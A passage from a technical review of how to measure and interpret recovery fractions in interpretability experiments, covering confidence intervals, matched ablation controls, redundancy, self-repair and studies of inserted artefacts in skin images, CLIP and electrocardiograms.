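Solving this quadratic gives the limits. If t = 1.0 with a standard error of 0.10, m = 0.6 with a standard error of 0.08, and v_mt = 0.004, the ratio is 0.60 and the interval runs from 0.46 to 0.75. If t = 0.10 and m = 0.06, with the same standard errors and covariance, the ratio is still 0.60, but the interval includes every value of θ. The interval is finite only if t differs significantly from zero. An unbounded interval is correct here because the data contain almost no information about the fraction.

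The other common method is the bootstrap. The experimenter draws photographs at random from the sample, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original, and recomputes the ratio of means. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each photograph's M and T are drawn as a pair, because they usually rise and fall together. If some resamples have a mean T near zero or of the opposite sign, the ratio jumps between large positive and large negative values, and the interval's limits are of little use even though they are finite.

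Resampling also has to keep measurements from the same source together. Okamoto and Sarti have scores for several layers and turns from each pair of dialogues, so they resample whole pairs. They report an average of 0.653 when patching towards the more expert speaker, with an interval from 0.597 to 0.713, and 0.660 in the other direction. Their intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because the 48 pairs come from at most 28 dialogues. The average dialogue therefore appears in more than three pairs, so the pairs are not independent. With skin photographs, the equivalent is to resample whole patients when a patient has several lesions or the experimenter has drawn several rulers on one lesion.

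### Looking at the results before the experiment is over

An ordinary 95% interval assumes that the experimenter fixed the number of photographs in advance. If they check after every hundred and stop when the result looks good, the chance that the interval misses the true value is well above 5%. Asiaee addresses this with confidence sequences, which give an interval after every new measurement. With 95% probability, all of these intervals contain the true value.

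For scores between 0 and 1, a simple interval for a fixed number n of measurements extends √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) on either side of the average, where δ is the permitted error rate. With n = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.030. The simplest confidence sequence replaces δ with 6δ/(π²n²) at each n, so that the error rates add up to δ over all possible stopping points. This increases the margin at 2,000 measurements to 0.070.

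A more efficient version uses imaginary bets. For each candidate average, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on whether the next score will be above or below it. If the candidate is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the experimenter rules out any candidate whose gambler reaches 20. This eliminates wrong candidates quickly when the scores vary little. Asiaee tested groups of attention heads in GPT-2 small on the task of naming the person who receives something. At 2,000 measurements, the margin for the average recovery was about 0.005. For a group of 13 heads, 102 measurements were enough to establish an average above 0.90, while the simple sequence needed 1,875.

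These intervals are for the average of the clipped ratios. They do not remove the bias from clipping, and even a very narrow interval can surround an average that small divisors have distorted. Asiaee mentions versions that work for scores without fixed limits but need further assumptions. An experimenter could apply those versions to M and T separately.

When testing a thousand features, the best one will look good partly by luck. The simplest correction is to divide δ by the number of features tested, which in this case makes the margin of the fixed-n interval above about 1.7 times as wide. Choosing the feature on one set of photographs and measuring R on another avoids the need for this correction.

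The experimenter may also want to use more of his runs on photographs where the ruler has a large effect. This changes the question, as an effect floor does, unless he weights the results to match the original mix of photographs. Asiaee weights interventions in a similar way, multiplying each result by the probability that the intended sampling rule would select that intervention, divided by its probability under the rule actually used.

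### When there is no effect to mediate

If the ruler has a negligible effect on the output for nearly every photograph, and so does resetting the feature, the report should say that there was no effect to mediate. This is the expected result for a control network that never learned to use rulers. Lee and colleagues similarly report that the ratio is not well defined, rather than zero, for latents that were inactive on all their test prompts. Readers would take a zero to mean that an effect existed and the feature did not mediate it.

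To conclude that the pattern has almost no effect, the whole confidence interval for the average T should lie within limits that the experimenter chose beforehand, for example −0.1 to 0.1. An average that is not significantly different from zero is not enough, because the sample may be so small that the interval also includes effects large enough to matter. The experimenter should also check the individual effects, because a ruler that raises the score on half the photographs and lowers it on the rest can have an average effect of zero.

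T can also be close to zero because two large effects cancel within each photograph. If the feature raises the logit difference by 0.8 and other routes lower it by 0.8, the mediated fraction is meaningless, but M and the direct effect D are both worth reporting. Retraining the network or changing the photographs could stop the effects from cancelling, and the ruler would then affect the diagnosis.

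### A reporting procedure

1. Before computing any recovery values, choose the output scale, the effect floor and the groups of photographs to analyse separately. Decide how many photographs to test, or use a confidence sequence.
2. Record all three outputs for every photograph, at a numerical precision much finer than the floor, and plot M against T.
3. Report the average T with its interval, the number of photographs below the floor, and how many of the rest have positive and negative effects.
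4. If the interval for the average T includes zero, do not report a ratio of means. Report T, M and D, and say whether the effect is negligible, mixed in sign or too uncertain to judge.
5. Otherwise, report the ratio of means over all photographs, including those below the floor, with an interval from Fieller's method or from resampling patients.
6. For photographs above the floor, give the median R and the number of values below 0 and above 1, without clipping. Repeat this at half and at twice the floor.
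7. If the feature was the best of many candidates, do all of this on photographs that played no part in choosing it.

A study might then report the following results. The ruler changed the logit difference by at least 0.15 on 164 of 200 benign lesions, and all of these changes were increases. Across all 200, the average rise was 1.0, and resetting the feature removed 62% of it (95% interval 55% to 69%). Among the 164, the median recovery fraction was 0.66, with nine values above 1 and none below 0.

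## When the score misleads

A recovery fraction can misrepresent the network even when all three runs behind it are sound. An edit can undo the ruler's effect through units that the ruler never influenced, or by disrupting the later layers. A feature that does mediate the effect can also score close to zero because something else takes its place.

### Full recovery through an unused route

Suppose a layer has three neurons, with activations (2, 0, 1) on the photograph with the ruler and (0, 0, 0) on the original. The malignancy score is the sum of the second and third activations. The total effect is therefore 1, and all of it comes from the third neuron. The first neuron responds strongly to the ruler, but nothing later in the network depends on it. The second could change the score but stays at zero in both photographs.

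Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, use these numbers to illustrate a problem that Makelov and colleagues described in 2023. They intervene along the direction (1, 1, 0), which combines the neuron that nothing depends on with the neuron that is silent. Scaled to length one, the direction has the value 1.41 with the ruler and 0 without it, so resetting it subtracts (1, 1, 0) from the state:

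(2, 0, 1) − (1, 1, 0) = (1, −1, 1)

The score falls from 1 to 0, so R is 1. Insertion also appears to work, because adding (1, 1, 0) to the original raises the score from 0 to 1. But the reset leaves the third neuron at its ruler value. It pushes the second neuron to −1, which cancels the third neuron's contribution without removing it.

Resetting the neurons themselves exposes the mistake:

| What the experimenter resets | State | Score | R |
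| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direction (1, 1, 0) | (1, −1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| First neuron | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Second neuron | (2, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| First and second neurons | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Third neuron | (2, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |

The direction consists entirely of the first two neurons, and resetting both has no effect. Comparing the direction with the whole state would not have helped, because that comparison detects directions whose effect exceeds the total effect, and here resetting the direction and resetting the whole state both give exactly 1. As Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge, the comparison measures the size of an effect, not whether the edit follows the variable that the network uses.

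Makelov and colleagues call the first neuron's direction causally disconnected and the second's dormant. They found a similar combination in a learned direction inside layer 8 of GPT-2 small, where patching removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. The layer's 3,072 activations influence the rest of the model only through a matrix with 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the layer's dimensions have no influence. They split the learned direction into two parts. Patching the part that the matrix turns into zero removed 0% of the preference, and patching the part that it passes on removed 13.5%. Replacing all of the layer's activations gave −8%, meaning that the preference grew slightly. When they similarly split a direction in the state after layer 8, one part kept most of the effect, changing the preference by 127.5% compared with 140.7% for the whole direction.

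They argue that such directions are common, because any layer of this type probably contains one if it lies between two parts of a network that communicate a feature. A training procedure that rewards large effects can easily find one. A sparse autoencoder latent can have the same defect without such training, because the activations that turn it on may differ from the ones its direction changes.

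Splitting the direction is not conclusive, because the result depends on what counts as a part. Makelov and colleagues show that rotating the axes of a similar toy layer turns the misleading direction into the one that carries the signal. They reply that in their real examples such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components of the model. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that intuitive and desirable explanations would also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the examples found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. For a ruler test, the split is most convincing when the architecture fixes the parts, as it does for a matrix that maps some directions to zero. Inside a layer with no such structure, a failed split is grounds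 for doubting the direction but does not rule it out.

### Damage and matched controls

General disruption of the later layers can also look like recovery. In the earlier example with an R of 0.75, the reset lowered the logit difference from 2.4 to 0.9, and the original gave 0.4. If an edit of the same size in a random direction lowers the difference to 1.6, its R is 0.40, so some of the 0.75 may come from damage. Subtracting 0.40 from 0.75 would not be justified, though, because two edits of equal size can do different amounts of damage.

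A useful control has to change the activations as much as the real reset does. A random latent from the same autoencoder usually doesn't, because most latents have the same value with and without the ruler. Resetting one of these changes nothing and gives an R of zero for any network. The experimenter can instead reset latents that respond to the ruler about as strongly as the tested ones but that nobody suspects of carrying its effect, or move the activations by the same distance in a random direction.

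When testing a group of latents, the control group needs a combined contribution of similar size, not just the same number of latents, because ten strongly active latents contribute much more than ten weak ones. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), a paper on whether a language model's written reasoning reflects its computation, describes a procedure that adds latents to the control group in random order until the length of their combined contribution matches that of the tested group within a set tolerance. The individual lengths can't simply be added, because contributions can point in different directions or partly cancel. For example, two contributions of lengths 3 and 4 at right angles have a combined length of 5.

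Two studies of language models found that removing a latent usually had a larger effect than a matched control. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, tested latents whose weights suggested that they promote a particular word. As a control for each, they used another latent from the same layer that was active at the same position and contributed an equally long vector. Removing the tested latent changed the word's logit more than removing its control in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, against 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) uses five controls of matched magnitude for each latent and reports that latents tied to one token do more damage than their controls even in the least active quarter.

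In both studies, however, the measured logit belonged to a word linked to the latent under test, so the controls were unlikely to affect it. Their near-zero effects show that removing a vector of that length does not by itself disturb an arbitrary logit, but not that the latent stands out among those that can influence the output. For the ruler test, the harder comparison is with other latents that raise the malignancy logit and change by a similar amount when the ruler appears.

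How often a latent is active also matters, because later layers may depend on a latent that is active on nearly every photograph, whether or not there is a ruler. Matching latents by how often they are active leaves some without a partner. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) ranks latents by how often they are active and pairs each latent in one group with the closest unused latent in another. Before matching, the groups' activity differed by 0.715 standard deviations. Requiring pairs to be within 5 percentile points of each other reduced this to 0.034, but only 55.2% of the latents kept a partner. With a limit of 20 points, 86.2% kept a partner and the difference was 0.165. If a ruler latent is active far more or less often than any other, it may have no suitable control.

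Two edits can also be the "same size" in different senses. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built two edits from the same group of latents, calculating the latents' values differently for each. They then scaled one edit to match the other, the reference, either in length or in how much it changed the model's whole next-word distribution. On 304 test inputs for a Llama model choosing between "is" and "are", the reference edit produced the intended answer 175 times. The scaled edit lost 11 of these answers when matched by length and none when matched by change in output. But in a smaller test, on 24 inputs about grammatical gender, matching the length separately at each word brought the two edits' results closest together.

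Matching by output does not work as a control for damage in a two-class classifier. Only the logit difference matters in the output, so the control would have to move it as far as the reset does, leaving nothing to compare. Matching by length is therefore the practical choice for the reset, although edits of equal length can affect later layers very differently. Edits to the input pose a similar difficulty. *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (2026), a study of brain recordings, reports that matching the size of two such edits cut the ratio of their effects from 7.33 to 1.42.

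Photographs without a ruler provide another check. Resetting the feature to its original value changes nothing on them, so the experimenter has to set it to zero or shift it by the amount a ruler would have added. If the feature responds only to rulers, setting it to zero should hardly affect the diagnosis. A large loss of accuracy means either that the edit does damage or that the feature also carries information about the lesion, and this check cannot distinguish the two. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that an unwanted effect elsewhere weakens the claim that a feature is specific but does not disprove its effect on the target.

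### Necessity and sufficiency in an image network

In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) compared chosen filters with random ones in both directions. Their network sorts small photographs into ten classes, such as dogs, ships and deer. It has 224 filters, each detecting one pattern anywhere in the image. For each class, they chose eight filters that respond more strongly to it than to any other class.

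To test sufficiency, they took images of one class and multiplied the activations of another class's filters by 30, 50 or 70. The network switched to the intended class in 76.3% of 270 trials (90 pairs of classes, three factors), compared with 6.7% for eight random filters. To test necessity, they set the filters to zero on images the network had classified correctly. (The paper gives both 100 and 1,000 as the number of images per class.) Accuracy fell by 38.3 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for random filters. This difference grew from 11.2 points with three filters to 34.7 with eight. It was only 4.7 points for deer, for which the network has fewer selective filters.

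The necessity result is the stronger of the two. Zeroing eight random filters did little harm, so the loss is not just the effect of disabling any eight filters. But the controls match only the number of filters. A filter chosen because it responds to dogs is probably more active on pictures of dogs than a random filter is, so zeroing it removes more activation.

The 6.7% success rate for random filters in the sufficiency test does not show that amplifying filters by such large factors is harmless. A trial counted as a success only if the network switched to one particular class. If amplifying random filters made every prediction wrong, with the answers spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, only 11% of trials would count as successes. Reporting how often random filters changed the answer to any other class would have shown how much they disrupted the predictions.

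These tests show that the chosen filters matter for their classes, but they do not give a recovery fraction because the total effect is unknown. Measuring it would require a counterpart of each image without the dog, and no image has one.

### When either of two features is enough

A feature can also have an R of zero even if it carries the ruler's influence. Suppose the malignancy score is the larger of two features, max(f₁, f₂), and the ruler raises both from 0 to 3. Resetting either one alone leaves the score at 3, so R is 0 for each feature, but resetting both returns the score to 0, so R is 1 for the pair.

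Unequal features give a less obvious error. If the ruler raises f₁ to 3 and f₂ only to 2, resetting f₁ lowers the score from 3 to 2, which gives an R of one third. Resetting f₂ leaves the score at 3, which gives an R of zero. Yet in the ordinary run the score equals f₁, and f₂ makes no difference to it.

Testing features jointly exposes redundancy, but a thousand latents form 499,500 pairs. Removing the feature with the strongest effect and then retesting the others requires far fewer tests. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) applies this method to GPT-2 small, whose attention heads researchers have studied closely on the task of naming the person who receives something. Three heads are mainly responsible for producing the name, and earlier research identified eight backup heads that take over when those three are removed. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone places a randomly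 chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking them by how much their effect grows after the three main heads are removed raises this to 94%.

This method fails if no feature has a noticeable effect alone, because there is nothing to remove first. Insertion can provide a starting point, because it detects either feature on its own. In joint tests, adding features to a group tends to raise R, and a group that covers every route has an R of 1 by construction, so a large group needs to be compared with random groups of the same size.

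Even a successful joint test does not show whether both features were in use. With f₁ at 3 and f₂ at 2, f₂ matters only after the experimenter has removed f₁. An R of zero for f₂ correctly describes what would change if f₂ alone stopped responding to rulers, but it would mislead someone who plans to remove the ruler's influence by suppressing f₁, because f₂ would preserve two thirds of that influence.

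### Features split over several latents

A sparse autoencoder can itself create redundancy or fragmentation. It may split what a person would call one feature across several latents, such as one for metal rulers and another for paper ones, or one for each end of a ruler. Resetting one of these latents undoes only its share of the feature. In a related problem called absorption, a specialised latent also represents what a general one normally would. If a latent for "paper ruler next to a mole" also carries the general ruler direction, the ordinary ruler latent can stay inactive on those photographs. Resetting the ordinary latent then has no effect, although the ruler information is present. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that suppressing the specialised latent would affect several properties at once.

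Training a second autoencoder from a different random starting point, or seed, shows how much a result depends on the seed. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained five autoencoders on the same layer of an image network and repeated this in three settings. Li removed a latent from one autoencoder, separately removed its closest match in another, and compared the resulting changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the squared distance between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first.

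Between 12% and 70% of the pairs passed, depending on the setting. None passed when the second autoencoder's directions were random or when Li shuffled the matches, so a pass is unlikely to happen by luck. Similar directions are not enough, because the latents must also be active in the same places and to the same degree. Li measures the mismatch between two latents at the layer itself as

1 + r² − 2rcρ

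where c is the cosine similarity of their directions, ρ is the similarity of their activity across the image, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Two latents with c = 0.95, ρ = 0.90 and equal strength seem almost identical, but their mismatch is 0.29, above the limit of 0.25. Predictions based on this formula were wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs in each setting.

For the ruler test, the experimenter would choose ruler latents in several autoencoders by the same rule and compare their R. If one gives 0.7 and another 0.2, R reflects the autoencoder at least as much as the classifier. To find the missing pieces of the feature, Li combines up to eight latents from the second autoencoder, each time choosing the one that brings the sum closest to the original latent's contribution. Resetting all of them together tests whether the feature was split. Even if the seeds agree, the feature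 may still be split, because all the autoencoders may divide it in the same way. Li's test also compares the network's entire output, so two latents could fail it and still have the same effect on one logit.

Stable latents can also have little or no effect on an output because the network does not use them to compute it. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, studied a network that estimates the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light in Antarctic ice. They identified latents for properties such as brightness and signal quality, using separate test data, matched controls and autoencoders from several seeds. Removing these latents, one at a time or in families, left the predicted direction essentially unchanged.

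Several common explanations for a low score do not apply here. The network computes the direction only from the state these latents describe, so information cannot reach the direction output by another route. Replacing that state with the autoencoder's reconstruction changed the direction by only 0.65° on average, compared with 56° for replacing it with an average state, so the autoencoder missed little that affected the direction. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also trained a new output to predict the size of the error in the direction, and that output did depend on some of these latents. Those latents therefore carried usable information, but the direction output made almost no use of it.

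### Compensation by later layers

When researchers remove part of a language model, the output often changes by less than that part's own contribution, because later parts change what they contribute. Researchers call this self-repair. How it affects R depends on what those later parts were doing before the removal. The table compares two cases in which a ruler feature adds 2.0 to the logit difference and one later unit reacts to the reset.

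| | Counterweight | Backup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature's own contribution with the ruler | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Later unit's contribution with the ruler | −0.6 | 0 |
| Total effect T | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Later unit's contribution after the reset | 0 | 0.6 |
| Mediated effect M | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| R | 1 | 0.7 |

In both cases, resetting the feature lowers the logit difference by 0.6 less than the feature's own contribution. The counterweight was already offsetting the feature before the reset, which removed that offset. R is correctly 1 in this case because the ruler's whole net effect depended on the feature. The backup became active only after the reset, so R is only 0.7 even though the feature supplied the entire effect in the ordinary run.

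Two papers from 2026 disagree about which case is typical. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent repair comes from counterweights. They gave four language models pairs of factual statements that differ in one detail and asked whether each was true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They moved these neurons' values in steps from normal towards those for the opposite statement, and measured the contributions of 81 later units.

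The contribution of a unit that switches on only when the signal disappears should stay level and then bend upwards. Instead, the contributions of 68 of the 81 units changed roughly in a straight line. Of these units, 52 opposed the main neurons and 16 reinforced them. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to three steps, and the lines predicted the contributions at two further steps with a median error of 9% of their range. They also found that the model's rescaling of its activations explained at most 4.5% of the response they examined.

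*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) attributes more of the repair to other components. It divides the repair that follows the removal of certain attention heads into contributions from heads already known to oppose them, from all the remaining components, and from rescaling at the end of the model. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads led to 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.51 came from the remaining components. When twenty or more heads were removed, the remaining components contributed at least twice as much as the opposing heads. Repair also occurred in a smaller model after crude rounding of the heads' weights, so it does not require removing the heads completely.

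The results conflict less than the papers' descriptions do. The paper calls the 0.51 a backup response, but the figure sums every component outside two lists. Newly active backups would add to it, and so would unlisted counterweights that stopped opposing the missing heads. Ahmad and colleagues can tell the two apart for individual units, but they selected those units by the words their weights promote, such as "true" and "false", and tested mainly true-or-false questions. Neither paper rules out the other's explanation for its own models. Moving the heads in GPT-2 XL step by step and plotting each component's response would be the most direct test.

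The same procedure works for the ruler test. The experimenter moves the feature from its ruler value to its original value in, say, four equal steps and records what each later unit contributes. If a unit's contribution changes linearly, its response is part of the feature's normal influence and R needs no correction. This holds even for a unit like the backup in the table, which contributes nothing in the ordinary run. If its response is linear, it must have been receiving a positive signal from elsewhere that the feature exactly cancelled, so 0.6 of the ruler's effect came by another route. A sharp bend suggests that the unit switches on only after the feature has largely gone, in which case R understates what the feature was carrying. A few steps cannot exclude every gentle curve, as Ahmad and colleagues note about their own lines. The response may flatten beyond the feature's natural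 range, so the steps should stay between the two values from the exact pair.

### Blurring an aircraft and suppressing a latent

In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) reports a large gap between the effects of changing an image and changing a latent. The classifier distinguishes 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Near its output, it represents each image as a 7 × 7 grid of cells. Sharma trained an autoencoder with 8,192 latents on these cells and chose eight latents that seemed to respond to recognisable parts, such as landing gear or fuselage windows. The tests used the 50 image patches that activated each latent most.

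Sharma then either blurred the part of the image where the latent was most active or set the latent to zero. The table gives averages over the eight latents.

| Intervention | Fall in the correct class's logit | Answers changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blur one cell | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Blur 3 × 3 cells | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur 3 × 3 cells elsewhere | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Suppress the latent in one cell | 0.007 | 0% |
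| Suppress the latent in all 49 cells | 0.098 | 0% |

Suppressing a latent everywhere had about 2% of the effect of blurring the larger region. This is not a recovery fraction, because the blur also removed parts of the aircraft unrelated to the latent. A latent for landing gear could mediate the landing gear's whole effect and still account for little of the effect of blurring the wheels, engine and lower fuselage together.

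Compensation by later parts of the network is unlikely, because after the autoencoder's layer the network only averages over the grid and computes the class scores. For the same reason, the contributions of different latents should nearly add up, so it would take about 46 latents with an effect of 0.098 each to match the blur. Sharma also concludes that the evidence is probably spread over many latents and locations, and suggests suppressing related latents in groups.

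Suppressing random control latents had almost no effect (0.000 on average). But most latents of a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given image, so suppressing one at random probably often removed nothing. A control latent of similar strength on the same image would have better tested whether 0.098 is unusual.

Copying activations from the blurred image into the run on the intact one would narrow the possible explanations. Replacing the nine cells shows how much of the blur's effect passes through that part of the grid, and replacing groups of latents within them shows how widely the effect is spread. Neither measurement separates the effect of losing the landing gear from the effect of losing everything else the blur destroyed. Separating them requires a pair of images that differ only in the pattern of interest.

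## What experiments with inserted patterns have found

Researchers have drawn marks on skin photographs, written words across pictures, added mains hum to heart recordings and appended trigger phrases to prompts. They often had the unmarked originals, but what they report are accuracy gains, counts of changed answers and other scores, not the recovery fraction R. Those figures sometimes allow a rough equivalent:

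A = (accuracy with mark and suppression − accuracy with mark) / (accuracy without mark − accuracy with mark)

Suppose writing a word on 100 photographs cuts the number of correct answers from 90 to 60, and suppressing a feature brings it back to 75. A is then 15/30, or 0.5. If a paper reports only the 60 and the 75, A still has a lower limit. At most 100 answers were correct without the word, so the drop was at most 40 and A is at least 15/40, or about 0.38. However, A also includes corrected mistakes that the word did not cause, so even this limit can overstate how much of the word's effect passes through the feature.

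### A microscope artefact in melanoma photographs

The experiment closest to the ruler example is in *ICON decomposition*. The researchers took 25,331 skin photographs in nine diagnostic classes and left out the 795 that already showed a microscope lens. They inserted an artificial lens into 0% to 90% of the melanoma images, in steps of ten percentage points, and trained a VGG-16 image network on each of the ten versions of the dataset.

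To measure how much each network used the artefact, the researchers tested the network on images with the artefact inserted at the same rate and again on the clean versions. The artefact raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the individual classes, by 0.2 percentage points in the 10% network, about 1.3 in the 40% network and 7.0 in the 90% network.

These gains look small because only the melanoma images differ between the two test sets, and melanoma is one of nine classes. A 7.0-point gain in the average means that the recognition rate for melanoma rose by about 63 points. The gains also exaggerate how fast the effect grew, since the 90% test set has nine times as many marked images as the 10% one. Per marked melanoma, the artefact raised the recognition rate by roughly 18, 29 and 70 points in the three networks. These are total effects, measured in correct answers instead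 of logits.

The researchers then audited the layers with a method that uses only activations and labels. Each test image has labels for nine artefacts and nine diagnoses. The method finds the combination of labels and the combination of neurons that vary together most strongly across the images, subtracts that shared pattern and looks for the next. It then divides each pattern's variation among the labels, starting with the one with the largest weight, so a label that merely accompanies a stronger one gets only the variation that the stronger one doesn't account for.

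Across the ten networks, the artefact's share of the logit variation that the labels explain rose from about 0% to 43%. Early layers of the clean network also responded to the artefact, because it was visible in the test images, but this response disappeared in the last few layers. In the 40% network, the response continued to the logits.

The audit also included the control timestamp, which no network had seen in training. The method gave the timestamp less than 1% in the last two layers of the 40% network, even when its correlation with the microscope artefact in the test images reached 0.95. A linear probe's score rose with the correlation. Two scores based on concept directions also raised false alarms: one stayed near 9%, and the other fluctuated between 0.5% and 11%.

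The method's low score for the timestamp is partly explained by its rule for marks that nearly always appear together. It assigns their shared variation to the stronger mark, so it could also undercount a second mark that the network did use. The correct answer may not be exactly zero, because a network can react to a mark it never saw in training. Running the network with and without the timestamp would show how much the timestamp affects the output.

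The 43% describes variation across images. It is not a recovery fraction, because the researchers did not suppress any feature. It also excludes variation that the labels don't explain, which was about 42% of the variation in the 40% network's logits. In a separate test on simulated images, the researchers could change each property of the picture and measure the real effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, the method's error in the layer before the logit was 0.22, compared with 0.39 for the best alternative. At the logit itself, a regression measure did slightly better, with an error of 0.14 compared with the method's 0.15. An audit of this kind can help researchers choose which marks and layers to test, and the paper recommends follow-up tests.

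### Words written over photographs

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained on captioned pictures to give an image and its caption similar encodings. It classifies a picture by finding the class name whose encoding is closest to the picture's. CLIP also learned to recognize written words, so writing "tiger" across a photograph of something else can make it classify the photograph as a tiger.

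Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, looked for latents in the last layer of CLIP's image network that respond to writing. They made exact pairs by adding words to photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. They chose every latent whose average value rose by more than 1 when the words were present, then added latents whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with one already chosen. In total, they selected 495 of the autoencoder's 49,152 latents.

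They set all 495 to zero and tested CLIP on three sets of photographs that contain misleading words. They do not report its accuracy on the same objects without the words, so the table gives the lower limit for A and its value if that accuracy were 90%.

| Photographs | Accuracy with words | Latents suppressed | Lower limit for A | A if clean accuracy is 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTA-100 | 66% | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 |
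| PAINT | 63% | 67% | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Materzyńska | 54% | 79% | 0.54 | 0.69 |

The same 495 latents restored at least half of the lost accuracy on one set, but possibly much less on the other two. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by only 0.7 points, so the model seems to use them for little besides reading. Joseph and colleagues chose the latents using pairs that could also have given an exact R, if they had kept some pairs aside for testing.

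Joseph and colleagues tried the same approach on pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the worst-performing combination of bird and background, CLIP classified only 22.4% of the images correctly. Suppressing the latents for the background raised this to at most 24.6%, or to 36.6% if they accepted a loss of up to four points on the other combinations. These results give lower limits for A of 0.03 and 0.18. They suggest that diffuse patterns such as backgrounds mix with other information early in the network, which would make them harder to remove separately.

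In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) suppressed attention heads instead of latents. CLIP's image network divides a picture into patches, and its attention heads collect the information for its answer in an extra token, the class token. Probes could identify the written word from the class token with over 99% accuracy at the final layer, but hardly at all in the early layers.

Hufe and colleagues ranked the heads by how much of their attention goes to patches with writing. They went down the list and removed a head's contribution to the class token when this improved accuracy on pictures with words, stopping before accuracy on clean pictures fell by one percentage point. They removed at most 10.1% of the heads in any model. Accuracy rose by up to 22 points on ImageNet photographs with added words, and by up to 31 points across all their test sets. These gains give only the numerator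 of A, but the denominator is also available for the pictures with added words because each has a stored original.

In a second experiment, Hufe and colleagues set the chosen heads' share of attention on the class token to values from 0 to 1 and scaled the rest to match. These heads seem to keep their attention on the class token when the image contains no writing. The more attention stayed on the class token, the less the written word affected the answer. (One figure caption gives the opposite direction, but the formula and the text support this one.) This is stronger evidence than the accuracy gains, because the effect responds to the intervention in both directions. Adjusting the heads' attention may also come closer to restoring their original state than cutting them off does.

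Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, argue that attention shows which parts of an image a head attends to, but not what information it passes on. They train a sparse dictionary for each head and examine which images activate its latents. In reading heads, these images all contain printed text but otherwise look different. They also use images with inserted text to measure how strongly attention to the text raises each latent. This does not measure the effect on CLIP's output, so their causal evidence comes from moving the selected heads' attention onto the class token.

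This intervention raised accuracy by up to 46.9% across five versions of CLIP and four test sets, and lowered it by at most about 1% on ordinary pictures. Liu and colleagues reduced that loss further by intervening only when a head's output was unusually large relative to its output on text-free pictures. Their main result, the accuracy gain, doesn't show what fraction of the word's effect on the logits passes through the heads.

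### Planted artefacts in electrocardiograms

In *Mixed Signals*, Varam, Aminosharieh Najafi and Atienza (2026) trained networks to classify ten-second electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. They planted an artefact in 98% of the training recordings from patients with a myocardial infarction (a heart attack) and in 2% of the others. They trained one network with each of three artefacts: mains hum, a calibration pulse at the start of the recording, and the effect of a filter that removes detail above about 20 Hz. They added the artefact to a random half of the test recordings.

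The artefact alone flipped 75% to 91% of the infarction calls. Its total effect was therefore large enough to cross the decision threshold on most recordings, although the flip rate doesn't give the size of that effect in logits.

Varam and colleagues then gave each network to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, without saying what was wrong. The model could run the network up to 30 times on practice recordings, inspect its activations and use 500 labels, but was not allowed to train it. It identified all three artefacts and edited the weights to stop the networks using them. In a fourth case, where a clean network performed worse because the patients were more seriously ill, it did not report an artefact.

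After the edits, the artefacts flipped only 0% to 2% of the calls. Even in the worst case, the flip rate fell from 75% to 2%, a 97% reduction. This figure compares the artefact's effect in two different networks, much as the interaction term of Zeng and colleagues does for a trigger. It is not a recovery fraction for a feature, because editing weights changes the network for every input and can block several routes from the artefact to the output at once.

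The networks' ability to recognise infarctions recovered less completely. Varam and colleagues measure it by AUC, the probability that a random recording with an infarction scores higher than a random one without. The edits raised the AUC from 0.67–0.69 to 0.84–0.86. Networks trained without an artefact averaged about 0.92 over all five diagnostic categories. If their AUC for infarction alone was similar, the edits recovered roughly 65% to 76% of the loss.

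The difference is plausible because a network that can classify by the hum learns less about the heart's own signs of infarction, and removing its response to the hum doesn't teach it those signs. Varam and colleagues selected for this problem by studying a network only if removing the artefact from the recordings recovered less than 80% of the lost performance. Exact input removal would still have given the correct T for each recording, but T does not include every effect the artefact had on the network during training.

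Because of this selection, the results also don't cover networks that work normally once the artefact is gone. Each result comes from a single run of the language model on a single network. Once the cause was known, no language model did better than the best conventional repair by further training.

### Trigger phrases in a language model

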